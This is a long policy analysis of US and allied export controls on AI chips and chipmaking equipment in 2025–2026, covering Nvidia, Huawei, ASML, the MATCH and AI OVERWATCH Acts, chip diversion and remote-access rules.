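A protected market helps a company only if it has enough products to sell there. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia shipped about three million Blackwell chips in their first year, by a count Huang gave in October 2025. Huawei has no doubt increased its output since, but from a very low level.

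Huawei's chips are also slower. According to its September 2025 roadmap, the Ascend 950, due in 2026, would have about half the H200's speed on 8-bit numbers. Only the Ascend 960, planned for late 2027, would match the H200, which customers began receiving in 2024. Huawei makes up part of the difference by linking more chips together. Its 2025 CloudMatrix system linked 384 chips and outperformed Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the time by about two-thirds. But it drew about 560 kilowatts against Nvidia's 145, according to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, so it used about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing. The extra electricity is expensive, but the expense is manageable because China has plenty of power.

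Huawei's limited output seriously weakens Nvidia's argument. Huawei depends on scarce high-bandwidth memory and on Chinese factories that cannot buy the best lithography machines. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an Nvidia chip sold in China does not take a sale from it. The Nvidia chip adds to Chinese companies' computing power, which is what the controls are meant to prevent. Nvidia's argument becomes stronger as Huawei's production grows, because at some point demand will limit Huawei's sales more than factory capacity does.

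The earlier years of legal sales don't support Nvidia's view either. Its Chinese revenue reached $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, more than in any of the previous three years, and Huawei kept developing its Ascend chips throughout. Access to Nvidia's products may have slowed the move to Huawei but did not stop it.

The Chinese government has done more than the American government to keep Nvidia's chips out of China since August 2025. American officials licensed the H20 that month, and the Chinese government then restricted purchases. It also restricted purchases of the H200. American officials approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it had made only a fraction of the shipments its licences allowed. The sales rose sharply over the following months before Nvidia stopped them.

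Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to AsiaOne. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, about six times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter, and Nvidia said its licences covered "small amounts". But even a much smaller stockpile would show that an American licence no longer guarantees a sale.

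Nvidia can fairly argue that American policy helped turn China away from its chips. Chinese buyers had seen Washington cut off one chip after another, and any government would then want a more reliable supplier. American proposals to require special features in exported chips also led Beijing to ask publicly whether the H20 contained hidden vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers. Nvidia denied that there were any. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and it has continued to hold back purchases since Washington relented.

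The prediction that Huawei would grow stronger under export controls is therefore probably right. It is much less likely that American permission to sell would now prevent this, because the Chinese government has its own reasons to reserve the market for Huawei and has twice acted on them. Nvidia partly concedes this when it says it needs a product that both governments approve.

### AMD and the lobbying in Washington

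AMD has the same interest as Nvidia on a smaller scale. The April 2025 licence requirement cost it about $800 million in charges on the MI308, a little over 2% of that year's revenue. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge was almost the same share of its revenue. AMD at first did better than Nvidia when licences became available, selling about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025. In May 2025 its chief executive, Lisa Su, made a milder version of Nvidia's argument to senators, warning that other technologies would fill the gap if countries could not get American chips.

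Nvidia and AMD compete fiercely elsewhere, but neither can take the other's Chinese sales, because the controls bind both. In Kennard's model, a firm supports a rule when it hurts competitors more than twice as much as it hurts the firm itself. The chip rules have not affected Nvidia and AMD that unequally, and Huawei, the competitor that both fear in China, is exempt from them.

Nvidia's largest known fight in Congress was over the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate attached to the annual defence bill in October 2025. The act would have given American buyers priority over customers in China and other countries of concern. Nvidia objected that private parties could use it to overturn the administration's licensing decisions. Microsoft, a large buyer of Nvidia's chips that would have benefited from the priority, supported the act. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell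 Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia successfully lobbied Congress to drop the measure, with support from the White House.

At the December 2026 hearing Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the GAIN AI Act, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat it, and of now claiming to support it. If his figure is right, the campaign cost about twelve minutes of Nvidia's revenue at the time. Huang's second principle, that Americans should get the best chips first, sounds very much like what the act would have required. In 2025 Nvidia objected to enforcing that principle by law, though a company can do so and still favour the principle.

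Huang's personal access may have been worth more than hired lobbyists. AsiaOne notes that the January 2026 decision to ease the H200 policy followed months of lobbying by Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that while Huang was briefly out of his job in November, President Trump called him twice and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The H200 decision also followed Trump's summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, so Nvidia's lobbying was not the only influence on it.

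### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress is close to taking part of the decision on chip exports away from the president. The AI OVERWATCH Act, also sponsored by Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The package also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.

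Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That version also included the Chip Security Act, on tracking exported chips, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking machines. Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), although it was itself restricting imports of approved American chips. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two.

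House and Senate leaders have since agreed to include the three export measures in the final bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. The next day Faisal, relaying a Bloomberg report, expected the text within days. The measures had not become law as of 5 December, but they have a very good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

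The ban would cost Nvidia little at first. It does not sell Blackwell chips to China now, and it has told investors to expect no data-centre revenue from the country. The act would mainly take away Nvidia's chance to change the policy. In 2025 Huang needed to persuade the president, who changed his mind. Under the act, no official could license a Blackwell sale until at least mid-2028, and Congress would have a month to block a licence for any less powerful chip.

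By then Blackwell will be old. Nvidia has already begun shipping its successor, Vera Rubin, and plans further generations. If the ban expired after 18 months and officials began to license Blackwell, China would get chips about as far behind the newest ones as the H200 was in early 2026, or somewhat further. Nvidia could tolerate that delay, provided officials did raise the limit.

### Who checks the customers?

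Export controls rely on the seller to notice when a buyer is misrepresenting itself, but the seller profits from the sale if it doesn't notice. At Nvidia's margins, turning away a customer who wants $1 billion of chips means giving up about $750 million in profit, while the harm from a diverted chip falls on the country as a whole.

Nvidia's commercial interests should conflict least with export controls during a chip shortage, when refusing a doubtful customer costs it almost nothing if another will buy the same chips. The temptation to sell to doubtful customers grows when demand weakens. It also depends on how Nvidia rewards its salespeople, since one who loses a large account may not get credit for the chips a colleague sells instead.

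Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, has become the main test of Nvidia's checks. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators at the December 2026 hearing asked about Megaspeed's purchases and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives.

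Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits by putting national security at risk and of lying about his company's sales. Mollman and Feldman report that Huang told the committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules.

In his written statement on Megaspeed, Huang said he had not believed the company was diverting chips, but he did not deny that diversion took place. He said that recent reports raised further questions and that Nvidia was investigating. More generally, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to "any customer it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. A company can more easily make such a statement truthfully if it asks fewer questions.

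American export law partly addresses deliberate ignorance. It defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Nvidia also tells investors that it could face penalties for violations it didn't know about. This gives it a reason to look harder for violations, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely investigators are to find one and how large the fine would be. A fine of a few hundred million dollars would be less than the profit on a single $1 billion order.

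Nvidia has responded by creating the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. It has also developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect diverted chips, and on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud customers to use it. These measures may well catch more suspicious buyers, but the people running them work for the company that sells the chips. Huang told the committee that no company could stop smuggling alone.

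In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. Senators also want to know why the government did not act sooner. The Commerce Department grants the export licences, and the Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for its secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

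## Do ASML and its American and Japanese rivals want the same rules?

Nvidia and AMD can gain little from a supplier club, because Huawei would never be in it. Some makers of chipmaking machines have more to gain. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA compete with Tokyo Electron of Japan, and American rules restrict them more than Japanese rules restrict Tokyo Electron, so they should want Tokyo Electron held to the same limits. ASML has no comparable foreign rival in its main business and should see little benefit in common rules. The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking machines that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the defence bill, offers a test of both expectations.

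### Who makes what, and how much goes to China

ASML, Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and Tokyo Electron sell 80 to 85% of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee wants much tighter controls, but its sales figures come from the companies. ASML has about 83% of the lithography market. Applied Materials sells machines for most other steps, Lam mainly sells machines that deposit and etch layers, and KLA sells machines that inspect the results. Tokyo Electron competes with all three in some products.

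China spent $38 billion with the five firms in 2024, 39% of their combined revenue. The table's 2024 shares for Tokyo Electron, ASML and Applied Materials come from Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), and most of the others come from company reports. The firms' financial years end at different times, from March for Tokyo Electron to December for ASML.

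| Firm | Country | China's share of revenue, financial year ending in 2024 | Financial year ending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | 36% | 33% |
| Applied Materials | United States | 36% | 30% |
| Lam Research | United States | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | United States | 43% | 33% |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 44% | about 40% |

ASML expects China to provide only about 20% of its sales in 2026, but that does not necessarily mean it will sell less there. In 2025, ASML's Chinese revenue rose slightly, to about €10.8 billion, but China's share of its sales fell because sales elsewhere grew faster.

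### What ASML has given up so far

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML said at the time that it was waiting for a licence. It never got one and has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

The next limits applied to immersion DUV machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. In September 2023 the Dutch government began requiring licences for ASML's three best models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. A month later the US government claimed control over exports of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over licensing for those two in September 2024. ASML said it expected no material effect from the 2023 rules and called the 2024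 rule a technical change.

These limits cost ASML little because Chinese customers bought its next-best machine each time, so ASML itself sold the substitute (S in the decision rule). After losing access to EUV, they turned to DUV and spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. When the Dutch government stopped sales of the best DUV models, Chinese orders for the older 1980i nearly tripled in a year. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

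ASML could also sell its limited supply of EUV machines to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Because China had no EUV machines, ASML had no income from servicing them there to lose. But a ban on all immersion machines would leave Chinese customers with no good alternative from ASML, and a ban on servicing would end ASML's income from the more than 300 DUV machines already in Chinese factories.

ASML has not always described losing the Chinese market as serious. After the United States imposed controls in 2022, ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, said that if China could not build chip factories, other countries would. He said there might be a temporary hiccup, but "it doesn't change the 2030 picture that much." KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, made a similar argument about his own customers. Both men had reason to reassure investors, and ASML now has reason to emphasise the damage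 when it talks to politicians.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) is the text of the bill as introduced on 2 April. Lawmakers have since amended the bill, and its details could change again in the final defence bill.

The MATCH Act sets two kinds of limit. The first applies to the whole of China and covers machines that China cannot yet make in volume and at comparable quality. It includes all immersion DUV machines, however old, and some specialised deposition and etching tools. The second applies to particular Chinese factories and covers nearly all equipment. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says these factories are run by Huawei and the chipmakers CXMT, Hua Hong, SMIC and YMTC. Factories in China that foreign companies already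 own and run are exempt.

The bill defines servicing broadly to include repairs, spare parts, calibration, software updates, training and advice given remotely, so ASML could not get round a ban on visits by helping Chinese engineers over the internet.

The Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make the equipment would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. The US government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for a country that was taking concrete steps. If the president signed the bill at the end of December, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the extension.

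If a country did not comply, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's machines. The bill would extend American jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain any controlled American content, or a chip presumed to depend on American technology. Almost every complex machine contains such a chip. The United States already applies a similar rule to many countries, but exempts 33, including Japan and the Netherlands. The government could also restrict American components, such as the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego for its machines.

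American officials could lift these controls once the country adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days if it weakened its rules. The House version expires after five years. ASML would lose the sales under either American or Dutch controls, since a Dutch ban would need to have much the same effect as the American one. A common control would give ASML almost nothing to offset that loss, because Nikon, which also makes immersion machines, has a small share of the market, and the rivals ASML fears most are Chinese companies that no allied agreement can bind.

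### How much could ASML lose?

IO+, drawing on the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that the act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's total Chinese sales at risk, compared with the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue usually cited. IO+ doesn't explain how the $9 billion was calculated, but it is close to a year of Chinese sales. If ASML's total sales were €40 billion in 2026, China's 20% share would be €8 billion, or about $9 billion. A total of €40 billion is plausible, since *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports record sales of €11.7 billion for the third quarter alone.

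The $9 billion is best read as an upper limit for one year, reached only if every Chinese sale stopped and nobody else bought the machines. The April text exempts existing foreign-owned factories and might allow sales of some older machines that do not use immersion. Chipmakers are also expanding quickly to meet demand for AI, so ASML could probably sell some of the machines elsewhere, though those that need EUV machines won't buy DUV machines instead.

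A second estimate is harder to interpret. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15% and operating income by 16 to 17%. Based on ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion. That is several times the usual figure for service revenue in China, so the estimate probably includes lost machine sales. If so, it implies that ASML's Chinese business is slightly more profitable than the rest, because income would fall by more than revenue.

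### What do the American toolmakers want?

The American firms have good reason to complain that they face tighter rules than their rivals. They need a licence for most sales to Chinese companies on the US government's Entity List, and often to service those companies' machines. Japan and the Netherlands restrict certain advanced machines throughout China but have not matched the broader American limits on particular companies. According to the House committee, the three American firms' sales to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. In 2024 Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion of equipment and ASML sold them $2.98 billion.

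ASML's figure is poor evidence of backfilling, since no American firm makes lithography machines. Tokyo Electron's figure is better evidence, because the company sells many of the same kinds of machine as the American firms. A common control would keep Tokyo Electron from earning the $1.23 billion and using it to improve its machines, though the American firms would not gain any of that money.

The industry's trade association, SEMI, has asked for common rules for years. In a letter on export policy, SEMI argued that controls by all the main producing countries "create a level playing field" and that unilateral controls on products available elsewhere generally do not work. DuPont made a similar argument after the American ban on CFC aerosols. But SEMI also wants controls to be narrow. Its position is partly a compromise, because ASML and Tokyo Electron are members too.

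Mark Dougherty, the president of Tokyo Electron's American unit, told Reuters in October 2025 that he too welcomed more coordination between the American and Japanese governments, according to TRT Balkan. The company may want this without wanting stricter rules, because a limit that the Japanese government helped to negotiate would probably be milder than one the American government wrote alone. DuPont preferred a treaty for much the same reason.

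The company pushing hardest for the MATCH Act is Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, which does not make chipmaking tools. Freifeld, in *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales*, reported in April 2026 that Micron was a driving force behind the act. Its representatives dealt with lawmakers throughout the drafting, and its chief executive met members of the responsible House and Senate committees. Two of the five companies the act names, CXMT and YMTC, are fast-growing competitors of Micron.

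This is a clear case of raising rivals' costs. Micron buys chipmaking machines and would lose no sales if its Chinese competitors could not get them. Two of the bill's four original Senate sponsors represent Idaho, where Micron has its headquarters, and New York, where it is building a huge factory. Micron gives these two senators a local reason to support the bill, though they may also be worried about Chinese chips.

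The toolmakers' position is less clear. Freifeld's sources said that Lam, Applied Materials, KLA and Tokyo Electron were also lobbying on the bill, but not what they wanted. TrendForce describes them as lobbying "from a different perspective" from Micron's. American disclosure forms list the subjects of lobbying but not the client's position. One *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed in July, lists the MATCH Act and export rules for chipmaking equipment, for example.

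As introduced, the bill would have banned sales to China of cryogenic etching tools. Lam and Tokyo Electron make these tools, which cut very deep, narrow holes in memory chips at low temperatures. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*, lawmakers dropped the countrywide ban after industry objected, although existing controls already kept Chinese chipmakers from buying the tools. A company has little reason to fight a ban on sales it already cannot make unless it hopes the rules will loosen. The Commerce Department can relax its own regulations, but it could not lift a ban that Congress had written into law.

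The act would also take away business that American firms still have. CXMT was not on the Entity List when the House committee reported, and it was a major customer of four of the five toolmakers. Lam's sales to Chinese companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. But its sales to all the companies that would be restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion over the same period, so new customers more than made up for the lost sales. The committee suspects that some of these customers were replacing the restricted companies. Limits on the whole of China would make such replacement much harder.

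American toolmakers have another reason to be wary of strict limits on ASML. A chip factory needs both lithography and etching machines, so if a Chinese chipmaker cannot get lithography machines for a new production line, it has no use for Lam's etching machines on that line. The MATCH Act would restrict both ASML and Tokyo Electron. American firms would benefit from limits on Tokyo Electron, their competitor, but could lose orders because of limits on ASML.

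The theory is therefore only partly right. American toolmakers want their foreign rivals to face the same rules, but they appear to want fewer restrictions for everyone rather than to have American restrictions extended to others. *US lawmakers press top chip equipment makers for details on China sales* (Alper and Shepardson) reports that in November 2024 members of Congress wrote to the five companies, saying they understood that some toolmakers wanted to limit future unilateral controls. Calls to hold foreign rivals to the stricter American rules have come mainly from politicians and Micron.

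### What is the Dutch government defending?

The Dutch government stepped up its opposition as the defence bill approached. On 18 November *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson who called measures with effects outside American territory "unacceptable between partners". Foreign minister Tom Berendsen repeated the objection in Beijing on 25 November. Quell reports that the next day trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. Prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

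Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. Afterwards the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Germany has a direct commercial interest, since Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines and Trumpf is another major supplier. Portugal has much less at stake, so its support suggests that some governments care about the principle regardless of who makes the machines.

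The Dutch record also supports the claim about sovereignty. The government has restricted ASML's exports three times since 2019, and in 2024 it took over licensing decisions that Washington had been making about Dutch machines. It accepts controls when it can decide on them itself. But none of those decisions cost ASML much, so they don't show what the government would do if security and the company's profits seriously conflicted.

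The MATCH Act would create that conflict. It would let the Dutch government avoid American jurisdiction by adopting its own controls with the same practical effect. If sovereignty were the only concern, the government might have offered a strict ban of its own. Instead it favours case-by-case licences, which would preserve much of ASML's Chinese business. This suggests that ASML's sales matter a good deal to the government, though it isn't conclusive, because few governments would want to legislate to meet a foreign deadline. Nicole Maes, a Dutch member of parliament, called the act "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy."

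The governments also disagree about the risk, but they are partly talking about different things. Šefčovič said European controls work and that there is "no leakage", but the American complaint is mostly about legal sales. ASML could sell the NXT:1980i to Chinese factories that said they were making older kinds of chip, and the same machine can produce chips of the 7-nanometre generation if a factory exposes each wafer several times. IO+ reports that Huawei's Ascend AI chips depend on this technique.

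American policy on Nvidia's chips makes it harder to persuade Europeans of the security argument. Washington takes a share of the revenue from Nvidia's H200 sales to China, while the act would stop ASML from selling China a machine it designed in the 2010s. An American official could answer that machines matter more, because a chip is out of date within a few years and a machine can make new ones for decades. That is a good argument for controlling machines, but it doesn't explain why the United States should profit from the chips.

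The Dutch also have to consider China's response. New Chinese decrees threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+. ASML could therefore break Chinese rules by obeying American ones. Beijing could also limit exports of critical raw materials. That would hurt European companies outside the chip industry, so the Dutch government has a reason to resist American rules beyond protecting ASML's profits.

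### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML's main public argument is that the act would defeat its own purpose by speeding up the development of competing Chinese technology. Dassen said this to reporters in October, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). The argument suits ASML, but it may also be true. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its output on an unproven local machine. If it cannot buy from ASML, it becomes a customer for the local machine and helps to find its faults.

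Chinese toolmakers did grow as controls tightened. The House committee reports that their share of the Chinese market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and their share of the world market from 1.3% to 3.2%. But Beijing had wanted its own machines before then. A 2015 plan called for Chinese immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030, and a state fund has put about $100 billion into the chip industry over three rounds. The committee argues that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much state money as they can use.

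Chinese companies have done best in steps such as etching, where most Chinese factories could still buy many foreign machines. If bans were the main cause of progress, they should have advanced fastest in the machines they could not import. In lithography they missed the 2025 target. A company linked to the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier had a prototype DUV machine on trial at SMIC in 2025. Reuters reported that December that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype, but it had not yet produced working chips. The comparison is unfair to ASML's argument in one respect, because lithography is much harder than etching. China, for example, lacks optics as good as Zeiss's.

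The committee partly accepts ASML's point. It says that controls on only a few machines give Chinese toolmakers an opening, because they can concentrate on replacing those few and learn by working with busy factories. It wants to restrict nearly everything at once, so that China has to replace every kind of machine while its factories are struggling. This might well slow China down more than the present rules do, but it would cost American toolmakers far more. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, adds that China will eventually push ASML out of the Chinese market whatever Washington does.

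Even if a ban would speed up China's development of its own immersion machines, as ASML warns, it could still delay China's chipmakers. Suppose, with invented dates, that a ban began in 2027 and led China to build a good machine by 2031 instead of 2034. China would have its own machine three years sooner, but its chipmakers would be unable to buy new ones for the first four years of the ban. ASML would lose seven years of Chinese sales and face a new competitor in other countries three years earlier. Faster Chinese development is therefore a much bigger problem for ASML than for a government trying to slow China's production of AI chips over the next few years.

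Stockpiles would shorten the delay. CXMT and YMTC have already bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so they would go short in only one of those four years. They could also buy more during the 150 days. A ban on servicing would have more effect, because without ASML's maintenance the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, even on machines China already owns. Critics reply that Chinese engineers could take some of the machines apart to repair and copy the others. That would be slow and wasteful at first, but the ban would give them a strong reason to learn.

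## Could any firm in the AI chip trade play the part DuPont played?

DuPont was useful to the governments that wanted to limit CFCs for three reasons. It was the largest producer, so its acceptance of a limit ended the industry's united opposition. It expected to sell the replacements. It also knew both products well enough to show governments that a limit was workable. Nvidia is also the largest producer in its market, but it still wants to sell to China, and the companies that have argued most openly for chip controls are mostly its customers.

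### AI developers

Anthropic has pressed for tighter chip controls since at least January 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay supporting them. A year later, in Davos, he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In July 2026 he wrote that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic also wants stronger action against smuggling.

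OpenAI has been less insistent. In March 2025 it told the White House that export policy should keep advanced technology from China while spreading American AI among friendly countries. That August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the chip controls, "my instinct is that doesn't work", because China might build its own factories or find other ways around them. OpenAI was also planning large data centres abroad, including one in the United Arab Emirates that needed American export licences, so it had a reason to want strict controls on exports to China but not to most other countries.

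Both companies have a commercial interest in the controls because they need huge numbers of chips and compete with Chinese laboratories that have fewer. Those laboratories have kept up partly by developing competitive models much more cheaply, as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports. One way to do that is distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Beijing company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If he was right, Anthropic was unintentionally helping to train a competitor and would gain directly if that competitor had fewer chips.

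In 2025 Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smuggling, and Jensen Huang said Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", using fear to obtain rules that would favour it. Sacks was talking mainly about state AI laws, but the charge fits export controls at least as well, since a chip ban harms Chinese laboratories and not Anthropic.

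Amodei replied that Anthropic had itself given up revenue. In September 2025 it stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they are based, and it later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Giving up revenue is better evidence of sincerity than a policy statement, but it isn't conclusive, because the cutoff also makes it harder for Chinese customers to distil Anthropic's models. Anthropic probably believes what it says about the danger and also profits from the policy, much as DuPont did by 1988.

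The larger difference from DuPont is that Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for a limit on someone else's product. They buy chips, so their endorsement doesn't commit any producer to anything. Micron is in a similar position, since it wants its Chinese competitors cut off from machines that it doesn't make. Anthropic and OpenAI do sell a kind of replacement for chips, because a company in Jakarta that can't get chips to run its own model can pay to use an American one. But Anthropic refuses to sell that replacement to the Chinese companies the controls are aimed at.

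AI developers know how much computing a new model takes, so they can help governments judge whether a limit will work. They have also run a private control, in the form of safeguards against distillation. According to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, a person familiar with the matter said these safeguards were increasingly effective and were partly why the Chinese company Z.AI missed a November release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. But knowing how to protect a model doesn't help much in finding a smuggled chip. Of DuPont's three advantages, the developers have a limited version of two and lack the most important one, a leading share of the controlled product.

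### Cloud companies and the GAIN AI Act

Some cloud companies, which buy chips in bulk and rent out their computing power, supported the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. To get a licence to sell advanced chips to China or another country of concern, a company would have had to certify that American customers had been able to buy them first, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that it was not offering the foreign buyer better terms.

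Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, promoted the act alongside its Republican sponsor, Jim Banks. Microsoft and Anthropic supported it, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it did too. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers in order to serve others, and that the act would solve "a problem that does not exist".

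Priority in buying scarce chips may not have been Microsoft's main reason for backing the act. That same month its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was shorter of electricity than of chips and might have chips in storage that it could not plug in. The act would also have let trusted American companies send chips to their own data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment. Microsoft and Amazon were building in many countries, and this would have spared them delays that their foreign competitors still faced.

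Part of the idea survived the act's defeat. Under the January 2026 rule on sales of the H200 to China, exporters have to certify that American supply is sufficient and that American orders will not suffer. But the Commerce Department enforces this condition through its own licences and can drop it when it likes.

### Renting instead of selling

A company in Shanghai can use a chip without owning it by sending its program and data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia and running the work there. The French company Cogema did something similar in the 1970s when it reprocessed other countries' fuel in Normandy instead of selling them plants. Renting has an advantage for a government that worries about the customer, because the owner can stop the service at any time, but nobody can recall a chip that is already in Shanghai.

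Google and Amazon have gone furthest towards this business. Both design their own AI chips and offer them mainly for rent. Their income from these chips already comes largely from S, the substitute in the decision rule, so they lose little when the US government forbids a sale of chips.

For the purpose of the controls, however, renting chips gives the customer most of what buying them would. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy restricted chips. For nearly twenty years the Commerce Department has held that providing cloud computing is not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In January 2026 the House voted to give the department power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means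 for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that Chinese companies came to dominate the rental market in South-East Asia. This was good business for Nvidia too, because it could sell chips to a data centre in Johor that it could not sell to Alibaba, and Alibaba could then rent them by the hour.

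### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department issued a rule against this trade on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. That arrangement is unusual and may reflect the political trouble over Megaspeed.

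Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule controls the chips and not the rental service. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and also covers a data centre that starts with other customers and later takes on Chinese ones.

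"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, adding up all the chips that serve such customers. With the scores that Nvidia's chips get on that measure, the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 Blackwell chips

Nvidia packs 72 Blackwell chips into a rack, so five racks are enough to exceed the rule's threshold. The rule still applies if an operator spreads the chips over several buildings but runs them as one system. Companies that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

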